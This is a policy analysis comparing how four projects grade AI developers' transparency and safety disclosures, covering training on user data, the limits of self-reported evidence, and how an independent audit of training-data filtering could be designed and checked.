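Business customers often get better terms. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and Google does not train on the prompts of people who use Gemini for Google Cloud. Mistral AI makes exceptions for its enterprise chatbot and the paid version of its API. Large customers can negotiate and may have legal duties to protect the data, while consumers mostly accept the default.

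The word "default" covers quite different practices. Once Alibaba has removed identifying details from users' content, they have no way to keep that content out of training. Meta trains on posts, photos and captions that people share on its products. It leaves out private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one person can make a friend's messages available for training. xAI trains on posts on X as well as conversations with Grok.

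The default matters because most people never change their settings, so a developer will probably collect far more conversations under an opt-out rule than under an opt-in rule. Opting out also has no effect on models already trained on a user's conversations.

A user can check the setting but not how the company handles their conversations afterward. The transparency index does not establish how many conversations each company uses, how long it keeps them, or how well it removes names and addresses. Two of its indicators cover part of this, namely whether a company names the products that supply user data and whether it explains how it tells users. A company could satisfy both without disclosing how it protects privacy.

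It is also unclear how much these policies affected the grades. User privacy is one of nine indicators for current harms, and each panellist decided how much weight to give it. Anthropic received a B- for current harms and Alibaba a C-, but the institute keeps panellists' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether Alibaba's lack of an opt-out contributed to the difference.

### One sentence under four methods

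Suppose a company publishes the sentence "We review training data for unsafe content." It would probably fare as follows:

| Project | When the sentence would count | Likely credit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | If "unsafe content" clearly included private information or child abuse | None, or one indicator of 30 |
| Stelling and colleagues | If it appeared in the company's safety framework | A little, as a vaguely described safeguard |
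| Wan and colleagues | Wherever the company published it | None, or one indicator of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | If a panellist thought it relevant | Unpredictable |

The results differ because the reviewers apply different tests to the same sentence. Reviewers of the White House pledges look for evidence of a promised action. Nobody promised to review training data, so the sentence earns no credit unless it happens to show progress on another promise. Reviewers of the frameworks look for a commitment by the company, and a description on a help page would not count. For the transparency index, the sentence hints at a method and a purpose but doesn't explain how the review works.

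Suppose the company writes something much more useful: "Before pre-training, a classifier scored every document for information about biological weapons. We removed the 2% that scored highest, and in tests the classifier missed 10% of hazardous documents." This disclosure could bring the company close to all three processing points in the transparency index if it also described its other processing methods. The disclosure would probably also earn more credit as part of a framework. But it wouldn't raise the company's score on the White House pledges, because weapons information isn't a matter of privacy or child protection.

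If the classifier had missed 60% of hazardous documents instead of 10%, the company would probably get the same credit from the first three projects. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel could mark the company down for a poor filter. Many companies reporting to the OECD warned that they could be penalized in this way for being honest.

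### What public evidence cannot establish

As in the Cambridge review, a low score can mean that a company does little or that it publishes little. For example, Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies zero for security of model weights, and the average score was 17%. It would be surprising if all 11 had left their most valuable files unprotected. In the 2025 transparency index, which covers a partly different group of companies, 8 of 13 disclosed how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index.

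Scoring can therefore persuade companies to publish more, which is useful. It also means scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into dealing with the reviewers. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their first scores for the 2025 index, the companies clarified or corrected their answers, and the average rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, though its training data presumably hadn't changed.

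A high score does not prove that a pledge changed anything, because the company might have tested its models or filtered its data anyway for commercial reasons. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and whether they would have acted differently without it. They also want commitments to specify what evidence would suffice to show success, and to fit each company's role. A pledge to audit pre-training data would make little sense for a company that only builds products on other companies' models.

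Agreement between the four projects is weaker evidence than it looks. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the two use similar methods. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its grades on safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading. All four projects rely heavily on what companies say about themselves, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The institute also tracks whether companies have submitted a report to the OECD, but the OECD does not verify the contents either.

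Reviewers' choices about what to count can also favour one kind of developer. The Future of Life Institute's indicator on fine-tuning treats releasing a frontier model's weights as a risk, because users can then remove the safeguards. DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Z.ai had all released their models' weights and received overall grades of F, F and D-. A developer of open models could fairly object that it loses credit for a choice that lets outsiders study the model. However, the privacy indicator counts in such a developer's favour, since people can run an open model without sending their conversations to anyone. The low grades also have other causes, as none of the three had published a safety framework.

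Filtered training data could help settle this dispute. The fine-tuning indicator makes an allowance for controls that resist tampering, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better than models with only post-training safeguards. An open developer that filtered its data and published the results could reasonably claim a better grade.

### What a data audit would need

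Somebody independent has to examine the data to find out whether a developer's data review works. The auditor would first need access to the dataset that trained the model, because a developer could otherwise present a cleaner copy. To help with this, the developer could record a cryptographic hash of every file before training starts and log which files each training run uses. The auditor could later check that the files still match their hashes. The log could be false, so the auditor might also repeat a short part of the training from a saved copy of the model and check that the weights come out almost the same.

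The auditor would also need to see what the developer removed. In the earlier example, the filter removed 208,800 of 10 million documents, including 9,000 of the 10,000 hazardous ones. An auditor who randomly sampled 4,000 of the remaining documents would have only about a one in three chance of finding any of the 1,000 hazardous ones that the filter missed.

A better method is to search where hazardous documents are most likely to be:

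1. The auditor runs a second classifier, different from the developer's, on the filtered dataset and ranks the documents by how hazardous they appear.
2. Experts read a random sample of 4,000 from the top 1%, which is about 98,000 documents. If 800 of the 1,000 remaining hazardous documents are in this group, they should find about 33. From this they can estimate that the whole group contains about 800.
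3. They read another 4,000 from the 208,800 documents that the filter removed. They should find about 172 hazardous ones, which implies a total of about 9,000.
4. The auditor divides 9,000 by 9,800 and concludes that the filter caught about 92% of the hazardous documents.

The true figure is 90%. The estimate is slightly too high because the auditor never looked for the 200 hazardous documents that the second classifier ranked low. It would be much too high if both classifiers missed the same kinds of documents. The auditor could reduce this problem by also planting known hazardous documents, written in unusual styles, in a copy of the raw data and counting how many the filter catches. This method would still be poor at finding deliberately poisoned documents.

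Confidentiality makes an audit harder but need not prevent one. The auditor could work on the developer's computers and take away only counts and error rates, so that private records, licensed books and weapons information stay with the developer. For abuse images, the developer could check its data against a hash list under the auditor's supervision, without anybody looking at the pictures. The agreement should let the auditor publish the method, sample size and results without the developer's approval, so that the developer can't release good results and suppress bad ones.

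Payment creates a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer payment for outside testing of their models, and that other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. A developer that pays its auditor and can choose a different one next year has some influence over this year's report. A regulator could reduce that influence by appointing the auditor and charging the developer.

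Finally, the auditor needs a written standard that defines hazardous content and sets an acceptable error rate. China's 96% pass mark does this for illegal and unhealthy content. A standard for weapons information could instead require a filter to catch a minimum share of hazardous documents. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and these would reveal much more about training data if auditors had such a standard.

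The definition of a hazardous document has to be precise enough for different experts to reach the same answer. Even with detailed criteria for each indicator, two scorers for the transparency index disagreed on about 11% of their initial decisions. A similar disagreement about which virology papers are hazardous could completely change an audit's result, because truly hazardous documents are rare.

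Thiel's search of LAION-5B met several of these conditions, including access to the data and a clear standard. It covered only one kind of harm and a small part of the dataset, but it established something about the data that LAION's description of its filtering had not.

For the companies in the transparency index, the indicator on third-party access to training data comes closest to showing outside scrutiny. IBM satisfied it, and judging by the other scores, Writer is the only other company that could have. The indicator requires only that a third party has direct access, so a company can satisfy it even if no one has used that access to look for hazardous, illegal or private material.
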